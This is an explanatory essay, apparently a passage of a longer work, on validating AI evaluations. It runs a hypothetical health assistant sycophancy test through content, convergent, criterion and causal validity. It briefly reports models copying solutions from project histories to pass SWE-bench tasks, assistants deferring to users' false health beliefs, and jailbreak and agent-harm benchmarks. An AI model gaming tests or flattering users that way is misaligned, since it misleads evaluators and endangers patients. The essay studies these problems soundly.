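In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a way to put a number on experts' opinions of an item. Each member of a panel marks the item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio is then

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where n_e is the number of panel members who call the item essential and N is the number who rate it. The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 clinicians call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.60.

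If eight of ten panelists rate an item "essential", its ratio is 0.60, just below the minimum of 0.62 that Lawshe's table sets for a panel of that size. The item would need nine votes, for a ratio of 0.80. The minimum is meant to rule out chance agreement. If all ten panelists voted by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, or for about two items in 40. Later statisticians found that the table described a two-tailed test as one-tailed, and Wilson and colleagues published recalculated values, so a team should state which table it used.

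An evaluation that uses the content validity ratio (CVR) should report how many experts rated each item. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* explains that N in the formula counts only the panel members who responded to the item. If four of ten clinicians skip a confusing item and the other six call it essential, the item's ratio is 1, the maximum.

Nursing researchers more often use the item-level content validity index, which is the proportion of experts who give an item one of the top two ratings on a four-point relevance scale. Mary Lynn proposed in 1986 that a panel of five or fewer should be unanimous and that a larger panel should reach at least 0.78. Eight votes out of 10 give an index of 0.80, so the item would pass Lynn's rule but fail Lawshe's. The experts do answer different questions, because an item can be relevant without being essential. Still, a team that chooses its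 index after seeing the votes can usually find one that gives the result it wants. The name is also ambiguous, since some sources, such as the statistics website Statistics By Jim, use "content validity index" for the average of Lawshe's ratios over all the items.

Such panels rate only the items in front of them, which is their most serious limitation. Statistics By Jim notes that Lawshe's ratio separates necessary from unnecessary questions but doesn't identify missing facets. Ten clinicians could unanimously call all 18 vaccine items essential, and the average ratio would be at its maximum even though the symptoms row was nearly empty. The company can partly fix this by asking the clinicians to list the parts of the domain before they see any items, and then to criticise the blueprint. Item-by-item ratings also miss duplicates, because if five items state the same belief in different words,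 clinicians could reasonably rate each one essential.

Agreement among experts also doesn't prove that they are right, and it matters who the experts are. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) used ten psychology graduate students at the University of Naples Federico II to rate the items of personality tests. The content validity ratios from their ratings were the baseline for an automated procedure that analyses the items with language models. If the procedure works, it could save a small team a lot of money. But agreement with the students shows only that it can stand in for them. Like the students, it could rate only the items that were written, so it wouldn't detect missing ones.

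The health company would also need people who know about AI models. Clinicians can tell whether a belief is false, whether it is dangerous and whether patients hold it, but they have no special knowledge of whether an assistant will misunderstand the wording or how the judge model will score a polite reply.

Formal ratings of this kind are uncommon in research on AI. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of work that applies psychological testing to language models, calls it crucial to evaluate the content validity of custom and model-written items, but reports that researchers rarely do. According to the review, the problem is hard to avoid because language models may have seen established human tests in training. Researchers therefore reword the tests or write new items, which may capture the construct less well than the originals. The largest expert reviews of items in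 AI evaluation have come from software engineering, where the experts examined both the questions and the scoring.

### Where benchmark makers get their items

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of how published benchmarks choose their items. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522, of which human reviewers accepted 445. In a check of 50 papers, the screening missed one of the nine that people would have included, so the review may have missed a fair number of relevant benchmarks, though nine papers are too few to estimate how many. The 29 expert reviewers coded each paper for what it measured, how it chose its items, how it scored them and what it claimed.

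People created new items for 43.3% of the benchmarks, and 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set, while 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which the makers define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items within it, for example by following a blueprint.

The frequency of convenience sampling, the use of whatever items are easy to get, is less certain because Bean and colleagues report two different figures. In their results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In their recommendations, 27.0% is the share that used it at all.

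The 39.3% figure fits their other figures better. Benchmarks that used exactly one of the four sampling methods add up to 47.6%. If each of the remaining 52.4% used at least two, the overall shares of the four methods must come to at least 47.6 + 2 × 52.4, or 152.4. Targeted, random and rule-based sampling account for 118.5 of this, so convenience sampling must account for at least 33.9. The total could be 27.0% only if the reviewers recorded none of the four methods for about 15 of the 445 benchmarks. The recommendations contain another slip of this kind. They give 38.2% as the share of benchmarks that reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, although the results give 42.6% for earlier benchmarks alone. Most likely, 27.0% of benchmarks used convenience sampling in part, and 39.3% used it in part or in full.

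The uncertainty in the coding is probably greater than the gap between those two figures. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 over 30 questions. On the sampling method it was only 0.122, even though the review counted them as agreeing when their lists of methods overlapped by about a third. On whether a paper defined what it was measuring, they agreed 53.7% of the time, or 0.073 after correcting for chance. The finding that 78.2% of benchmarks offered a definition is therefore much less certain than its precision suggests. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the findings that 47.8% of those definitions were contested (0.317) and that 53.4% of papers had evidence of validity (0.305). The finding that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests has no published agreement figure of its own.

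The benchmarks are still at fault, since reviewers who can't agree on whether a paper defines its subject have presumably not read a clear definition. Convenience sampling can also do harm, even when the borrowed items are excellent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, which is reasonable in an exam for people. But a model's score on these problems doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

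### Items written by a language model

A company that finds ten empty cells in its blueprint will be tempted to have a language model fill them. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31.2% of benchmarks included items that language models had generated, and 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size, though some of those examples may have been made from templates.

A model can write 200 prompts in a minute, but they won't necessarily cover the domain. If the staff ask for "200 false health beliefs", they will probably get many famous myths, just as they did when they wrote the items themselves. Asking for a few items in each cell of the blueprint works better, because the blueprint then determines the coverage and the model only supplies the wording.

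Even with a blueprint, a model can't write items on request about misconceptions that it would itself state as fact, because it first has to identify the belief as false. If the company's assistant runs on the same model, the items will leave out the beliefs on which the assistant is most likely to mislead people. This is partly an advantage for a narrow measure of sycophancy, since the remaining failures are less likely to come from ignorance. But it is a serious omission when deciding whether to release a health assistant, and the pharmacist's records are a better source of items for that purpose.

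Near-duplicates create a false impression of precision. Imagine that the 200 prompts contain only 40 different beliefs, each in five wordings, and that the results for wordings of the same belief correlate at 0.8 (an invented figure). With n items in groups of m and a correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of items is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

which here is 200/4.2, or about 48. For a failure rate of 35%, the standard error is then about 6.9 percentage points, hardly better than the 7.5 for the original 40 items, while a team that treated all 200 as independent would report 3.4. Rewordings are still worth having, as Bean and colleagues recommend, because they show whether the assistant is consistent about a belief. But they don't extend the evaluation to new beliefs.

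Unintended cues are harder to notice. The company already needs some items in which the user's belief is true, because an assistant that contradicts everybody currently gets a perfect score. Suppose a model writes these items too, and begins most of the false beliefs with "My cousin told me" and most of the true ones with "My doctor said". The assistant can then score well by agreeing only when the user cites a doctor, without evaluating the belief. To check for this, the staff can delete the belief from each prompt and ask somebody to guess from the rest whether it was true. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the prompts contain a cue. The staff can then swap some of the openings so that each appears equally often with true and false beliefs, which removes this cue but not others they haven't thought of.

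*Large Language Model Psychometrics* warns that when models write the items, their biases and limited abilities can introduce unrelated factors or leave the construct poorly covered. The warning dates from May 2025, and newer models write much better, but fluent prompts make these problems harder to spot. A person reading the 200 prompts one at a time would find each of them reasonable.

### Tests that reject correct answers

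Scoring can also require things outside the concept, even when the prompts are carefully written. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real request to fix or improve open-source software. The model is given the request and the code, but not the tests used for scoring, and writes a change. It passes only if the change passes every test. The construct is roughly the ability to do what the request describes.

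SWE-bench Verified was itself created through expert review. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in 2024 software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three engineers to each problem, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The remaining 500 became a standard measure of progress.

For the 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 of the 500 problems, and a further team checked any problem they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name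 would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never mentioned. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it covered (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, which nobody audited, because OpenAI chose the 138 on the grounds that its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Unfair tests make models fail, so a sample of failures will contain more than its share of unfair tests. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because a model that benefits from a lenient test passes.

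Even the minimum was enough to spoil comparisons between the best models. If those 82 problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the top score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such problems that seemed almost impossible, and treated this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its second audit, began with an automated filter that examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4%, these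 are percentages of all the public tasks, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The second audit also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two groups. These tests leave out part of the construct, so one benchmark's scoring had both classic failures of content validity, which pushed scores in opposite directions. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the engineers were right about the 249 tasks, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of them. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped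 the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The three engineers who reviewed each problem in 2024 may have missed so much because they were less thorough than the later reviewers, but the later reviewers also knew where to look. It is hard to notice, just by reading a test, that it would reject a solution nobody has written yet, and much easier when looking at a failed solution that appears to be correct.

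The health company's judge model could have the same faults. If its scoring rule requires the words "that is not true", it will fail a reply that corrects the user tactfully. If the rule requires the assistant to recommend a doctor, it adds a requirement that isn't in the definition. If the rule passes any reply that contains a correction, it will pass one that explains that antibiotics don't cure colds and then tells the user to finish the packet anyway. Ten clinicians who rated the 40 prompts would not catch these faults, because they never saw the scoring rule. The staff can find the first two faults by reading the replies that failed, but they have to read the replies that passed to find the third.

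## Do the scores agree with other measures of the same thing?

Even after the health company fills its blueprint and repairs its scoring rule, it still has only one way of measuring sycophancy, so its staff can't tell how much of a score comes from the assistant's tendency to give way and how much from the format of the test. They need a second measure that works differently, so they can check whether the two agree (convergent validation) and whether both agree less with measures of other things, such as medical knowledge (discriminant validation). Adcock and Collier treat these checks as a single type of validation, which makes sense because a team learns little from either one alone.

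The standard procedure comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959). They regarded every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measuring it. They placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Rerunning the company's 40 items five times is at the reliability end, while comparing those items with clinicians' ratings of real conversations is much nearer the validity end.

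### Two traits and two methods

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. The smallest has two traits and two methods. The company could measure sycophancy and factual knowledge, each with both multiple-choice items and conversations that a judge model rates. In a multiple-choice sycophancy item, a user states a false belief and the assistant picks one of four replies. A multiple-choice knowledge item is a plain medical question with four possible answers.

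The staff run all four tests on 60 assistants built on different models. They reverse the sycophancy scores, so that a high score is good in every column. The brackets hold each test's reliability, and the other numbers are correlations. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Sycophancy, conversations | Knowledge, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
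| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.62 | (0.90) | | |
| Sycophancy, conversations | 0.48 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Knowledge, conversations | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.55 | (0.82) |

The two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.48 and the two knowledge tests at 0.66. Campbell and Fiske require such correlations to be significantly above zero and large enough to justify further study, and both are. Each should also exceed the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, which here are 0.25 and 0.30. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, though they admit it seems too obvious to state.

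They would also like two tests of the same trait to correlate more highly than tests of different traits that share a method. The knowledge tests just meet this criterion. The sycophancy tests don't, because the correlation between them is 0.48, lower than the 0.62 and 0.55 between different traits tested by the same method. Their last criterion is that the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method. The company would need at least a third trait to check this, since two traits have only one correlation between them.

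Sycophancy and knowledge correlate more strongly when both are measured the same way. The correlation is 0.62 when both tests are multiple choice and 0.55 when the judge model rates both, but no more than 0.30 when the methods differ. The traits are the same in each case, so most of the difference probably comes from the shared methods. Some models may favour the longest option whatever the question, and the judge may give fluent replies high marks on both traits. The staff could make the options similar in length and have a different judge model rate one of the traits.

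Without the whole matrix, they might have wrongly concluded from the multiple-choice tests that sycophancy is mostly ignorance, or settled for the correlation of 0.48 between the two sycophancy tests.

Campbell and Fiske reviewed correlation matrices from the psychological literature and found that scores usually depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. In one study, classmates' ratings of children's honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the children's courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

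*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies their criteria to user simulators, which are AI models that play a user with an assigned personality. It scores six facets of personality by three methods and runs 360 tests in total, with 75 personas in each combination of simulator design and model. Measures of the same facet correlated significantly in 99% of the tests, with a mean correlation of 0.73. The same-facet correlation was higher than those between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and higher than those between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. Only 68% of the tests met all three criteria, so a report on convergence alone would have missed failures in almost a third of them. Discrimination was weakest for creative imagination and intellectual curiosity. Psychologists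 usually group both under openness, so some of their overlap may be real.

When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that perhaps neither works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automated methods of scoring text on the same psychological scales and finds a mean correlation of 0.06 between them. Correlations between different scales were similarly low, which the paper takes as a sign that neither method systematically confuses one construct with another. But random scores would also produce low correlations, so these are evidence of validity only if a measure also agrees with another measure of the same construct.

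Discriminant evidence is also never complete. The company can show that its sycophancy scores differ from its knowledge scores, but it hasn't tested whether the sycophancy scores differ from measures of politeness, so they might still measure that instead.

### Allowing for unreliable measures

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures. If the errors are independent, the size of the effect is

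observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose two measures of sycophancy would correlate at 0.8 without measurement error, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.52. A team that didn't know the reliabilities might decide that the measures have little in common. Lin uses the same relationship to show that a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfect criterion.

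A team can also correct for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. In the matrix, this raises the correlation between the two sycophancy tests from 0.48 to 0.58. But it also raises the correlations between sycophancy and knowledge within each method, from 0.62 to 0.71 and from 0.55 to 0.68. Unreliability therefore doesn't explain why the sycophancy tests failed the comparison.

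The correction needs the right kind of reliability estimate. If a test's scores barely change between identical reruns but change a lot when the prompts are reworded, a correction based on reruns will be too small. Underestimating reliability makes the correction too large and can push the corrected correlation above 1. The correction also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which can be false. If the same judge model scores both tests and misreads sarcasm, it will misread it in both, which makes the scores agree more.

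The choice of models also matters because, as Campbell and Fiske warn, a narrow range of scores lowers correlations. If all ten assistants the company tests fail between 2% and 5% of the items, even two good measures may rank them quite differently.

Campbell and Fiske preferred to inspect the matrix carefully rather than rely on summary statistics. Later methodologists have built statistical models for it. Marsh et al. extend the original framework with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the constructs would correlate without measurement error.

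### How little a dozen models can show

Few companies could test 60 assistants. With 12, a correlation of 0.70 looks like strong agreement, but it is compatible with almost anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. The usual calculation converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of r = 0.70, Fisher's z is 0.867, and with 12 models its standard error is 0.333. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back to correlations gives a range of about 0.21 to 0.91. The company would need 103 models to narrow this range to roughly 0.59 to 0.79.

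Even this assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a second version may add little to the first. If, hypothetically, 12 related models carried only as much information as six independent ones, the interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.96. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by resampling whole families of models to calculate its intervals.

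*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, with AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

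Wang and colleagues found their best evidence of convergence between AgentHarm and a test of whether models comply with forbidden requests disguised by jailbreak templates. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. Resampling by developer gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, wider than the roughly 0.4 to 0.9 that would result from treating the models as independent.

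Lin warns against treating repeated outputs of one model as independent participants, so a company with only one assistant would not get a larger sample of assistants by generating a thousand replies. The company can still check whether the 40 beliefs that lead the assistant to give sycophantic answers in multiple-choice items also do so in conversation. That correlation is across beliefs, so it shows which beliefs lead to sycophantic answers but not which assistants are sycophantic.

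### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two measures can agree because both depend on general capability, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size predicts performance so well that statistical estimates of particular capabilities can become proxies for size.

A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains after adjusting for a third variable. Suppose two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.70, and each correlates at 0.80 with a measure of general capability (invented numbers). The partial correlation is

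(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.06 / 0.36

or about 0.17. Most of the apparent agreement was agreement about which models are strong. The adjustment can also remove too much, though. If capable models really do resist false beliefs better, some of what it takes out is genuine variation in sycophancy.

Scores on two tests can also agree because the same judge model produced them. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, assistants that write long answers will do well on both tests. Two different judges may also share a bias, especially if they come from the same developer.

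Two tests can agree simply because they share items. If two 40-item tests use 20 of the same scored replies and all the items vary equally, the tests will correlate at about 0.5 even when no item is related to any other. Campbell and Fiske noticed this problem in a personality inventory that counted the same item towards several traits. It can easily happen in AI evaluation, since many benchmarks borrow items from earlier ones.

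Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed to measure, and compared how similarly they ranked the models. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks of the same capability.

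Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those that claimed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues think this may reflect inconsistent definitions, so weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are invalid. One bias benchmark might count slurs while another measures unequal treatment, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Safety scores that follow capability

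The best-known warning about capability came from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who worried in *Safetywashing* that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To measure the overlap, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. Results were generally similar for 27 base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

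| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
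| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.675. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They invoked the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

The two results most relevant to the health company's evaluation suggest opposite correlations with capability. Its items resemble TruthfulQA's because both concern popular misconceptions, which knowledge helps a model reject. But the more capable models in the study were more sycophantic. If both effects influence scores on the 40 items, they could cancel out, and a near-zero correlation with capability would then hide two strong relationships.

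Ren and colleagues describe the negative correlation for sycophancy as low, which suits their purpose, because a developer could not have improved the score just by building a stronger model. For discriminant validation, however, the size of a correlation matters regardless of its sign. A correlation of −0.67 means the two rankings share about 45% of their variance. Desai and colleagues therefore use absolute values when they test whether a benchmark is mislabelled.

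The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later studies have had mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which evaluates whether AI agents choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's quality and its safety. But Desai and colleagues confirmed a problem with BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the BBQ questions whose text contains enough information to answer them. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. They report that this score is often the only bias result developers publish for new commercial models.

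Wang and colleagues found that how closely a benchmark's scores agree with another measure can depend on how the benchmark combines its results. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, although that correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

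High correlations with existing measures count against a measure when its makers claim that it captures something new. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. In the part of the data they examined, its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental ability, so the data gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

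The health company should make the same comparison. If its sycophancy score correlates at 0.80 with an ordinary medical exam, and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.85, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.97 (invented numbers). Apart from measurement error, the sycophancy evaluation then ranks these assistants almost exactly as the exam does, so the company didn't need to build it. If the staff had wanted a cheap replacement for the exam, 0.97 would be excellent.

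### Models' descriptions of themselves

Asking a model whether it flatters people is easier than observing how it talks to them, so researchers have given language models personality questionnaires and compared the answers with the models' behaviour. This tests convergent validity with two very different methods, and the results have often agreed poorly.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) finds that models describe their own traits consistently, but that these descriptions don't consistently predict what the models do in other tasks. When the two are significantly related, the relationship often differs from the one psychologists find in people.

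*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-descriptions on four traits with their choices in situations built from the questionnaire's own statements. The self-descriptions predicted behaviour poorly, and they often failed to predict even which models would show more of a trait than others. Building the situations from the statements reduces the chance that the mismatch arose only because the questionnaire was too general, as when someone who calls herself cautious still drives fast.

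*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether the mismatch comes from language models or from the instruments. It compares the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits, with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which concerns a specific action, across 11 models and four tasks. In people, the narrower instrument predicts behaviour with a correlation of about 0.47, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect match from models.

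The experiment also varies whether a model answers the questionnaire and does the task in the same conversation. The two methods should be independent, but in a shared conversation, a model that has just described itself as honest still has that answer in its context when the task begins. Lin points out that earlier replies push later ones towards consistency, so agreement within one conversation may show only that the model stayed consistent with its earlier answer. If the company asks its assistant about flattery, it should do so in a separate session from the sycophancy items.

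Human ratings provide a third point of comparison. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares the self-descriptions of 25 models with ratings of 2,500 of their responses and reports a gap between the two. Paid human raters and judge models both rated responses, and no judge rated models from its own developer, to avoid favouritism. Using both kinds of rater is a sensible precaution, because a team that relied on judge models alone might report convergence that people reading the same responses would not confirm.

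Some of the evidence is positive. In one study that Lin describes, chatbots' self-descriptions correlated weakly with users' impressions of them, but agreeableness was a consistent exception. Ma and colleagues didn't use self-descriptions. They measured models' positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, and the results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models wrote. That correlation is impressive, but both measures concern the emotional tone of words, so it is closer to reliability on Campbell and Fiske's continuum than a comparison between a questionnaire and a difficult conversation would be.

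For the health company, a model's description of itself is weak evidence either way. An assistant may deny being sycophantic only because it has learned that people like that answer.

### Checking against a measure the team trusts more

In criterion validation, unlike the comparisons so far, a team trusts one measure more than the other. It calls that measure the criterion and checks how well the other predicts it. For the health company, the criterion might be clinicians' ratings of what the assistant tells real users after release. Those ratings can be imperfect, but if the company uses its score to decide whether an assistant is fit for release, conversations with real users are closer to what it cares about than 40 invented prompts are.

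Clinicians should rate those conversations without knowing the assistant's score. Campbell and Fiske's best data came from an assessment of trainee psychologists, who rated themselves and were rated by their teammates and by staff. For assertiveness, the staff's and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.71, but the teammates' ratings and the trainees' own correlated at only 0.46. The staff had seen the other ratings before making theirs, which may explain part of their agreement with the teammates. A clinician who knows that an assistant failed 35% of its sycophancy items may look harder for sycophancy.

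The release rule makes it hard to study how well the scores predict behavior in use. If the company releases only assistants that score 20% or lower, it never learns how those with 35% would have behaved. The remaining scores cover a narrow range, which lowers their correlation with the clinicians' ratings, and the company may wrongly conclude that its evaluation is useless. A supervised trial with volunteers could include some assistants that failed the rule, as long as clinicians correct any bad advice before the volunteers act on it.

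Actual harm would be a more important criterion than clinicians' ratings, but it is usually too rare to use for comparing assistants. In an invented example, if one conversation in 10,000 leads somebody to abandon a treatment she needs, an assistant with 20,000 conversations will produce about two cases. If a second assistant produced four cases in as many conversations, the company could conclude almost nothing about which is safer. Clinicians' ratings of ordinary conversations are a compromise, and the company needs separate evidence that the conversations they rate badly are the ones that lead to harm.

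Even a high correlation may not support the 20% threshold. Suppose three assistants fail 20%, 30% and 40% of the items, and give way to 5%, 10% and 15% of the false beliefs that real users state. The correlation is perfect, but the failure rates are much lower with real users. The company can use the evaluation to choose the best assistant, but to judge whether any of them is good enough, it has to decide what failure rate it can accept in real conversations and work out which score corresponds to that rate.

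Validation should also test whether the sycophancy score predicts anything that a cheaper test doesn't. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check, using success at customer-service tasks in a simulated shop as the outcome. A combined score from two knowledge tests correlated with success at 0.60. After they adjusted for knowledge, none of the three safety scores showed a detectable relationship with success. Their sample was too small to settle the question, because it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The tasks were also simulated, so even a clear result would not have established how the models behave with real customers.

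## Is the score produced by the property it is named after?

Evaluators may not know what produces a score, even when it agrees with another measure or predicts how an assistant treats real customers. The health assistant may fail 35% of its items because it defers to users, or because it lacks the medical knowledge to answer correctly. In the second case, training it to defer less would only make it persist in its errors.

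### A cause or a body of evidence

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that validity depends only on this causal question. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. They say their account is concerned with existence, reference and causality, while the mainstream view is concerned with knowledge, meaning and correlation.

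A score can correlate with a property that does not produce it. Suppose developers who reward agreeable answers also tend to reward long ones. Assistants' sycophancy scores will then correlate with the length of their replies, but nobody would call the 40 items a measure of length. A whole pattern of correlations can mislead in the same way. For Cronbach and Meehl, a score's name is justified when the score relates to other scores as the theory of the construct predicts. Those relations could hold even if nothing in the assistants corresponded to the name.

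According to the *Standards*, the better the company supports its reading of the 35%, the more valid the reading. On the causal theory, gathering support is only a way to find out whether the test is valid and can't make it valid. The theory also holds that validity doesn't come in degrees or depend on reliability, and that it belongs to the test rather than to an interpretation of the scores.

A test can satisfy the definition even if the property it is named after has little effect on the score. If sycophancy moves the score by one point and ignorance moves it by thirty, variation in sycophancy still produces variation in the score. Requiring that nothing else affect the score would rule out every evaluation, since every item also takes reading and some knowledge. Defenders of the theory can consistently reply that what a test measures is a separate question from how well it measures. But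 the company mostly wants to know how much of the 35% is sycophancy, and a yes or no doesn't help with that.

In human testing, "variation" usually means differences between people. Similarly, differences in sycophancy between assistants can cause differences in their scores without anything inside one assistant rising and falling as it works through the items. A company with a single assistant has no variation to explain until it compares the assistant with other versions or creates some variation itself.

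### If models have no such property

Lin applies the causal theory to language models and concludes that good psychometric statistics don't establish what, if anything, a score refers to. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future," but anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. Lin recommends looking for "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that a model works as a person does.

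Sycophancy is an easier case than anxiety, because the company can look for a disposition without supposing that the assistant wants to please anyone. It can test whether the assistant becomes more likely to assert a falsehood, or to leave one uncorrected, when the user has said she believes it. If this shift appears across topics and wordings, the assistant has a disposition that the score could measure.

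The assistant might have no single tendency to give way. It might do so about supplements because it learned from advertisements, do so about symptoms because its developers trained it to reassure people, and hardly ever do so about vaccines. These would be separate habits with the same name. On the causal theory, the 40 items would then not measure sycophancy, because there would be no single attribute that varies.

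The evidence view is less strict. If the items represent real conversations well, 35% can still be a sound estimate of how often the assistant leaves users with false beliefs, and the company can use it to decide on a release. But the company can't expect a similar rate on a topic it hasn't tested, or expect one fix to correct every habit.

The dispute matters most once the company starts acting on the score. A score that predicts well is good enough for choosing between two finished assistants, whatever causes it. It may not be enough for training an assistant to lower its score, because training may change whatever is easiest to change. If ignorance caused most of the failures, the assistant can pass by learning forty facts and still be as ready as before to give way on the forty-first.

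### What happened between the prompt and the reply

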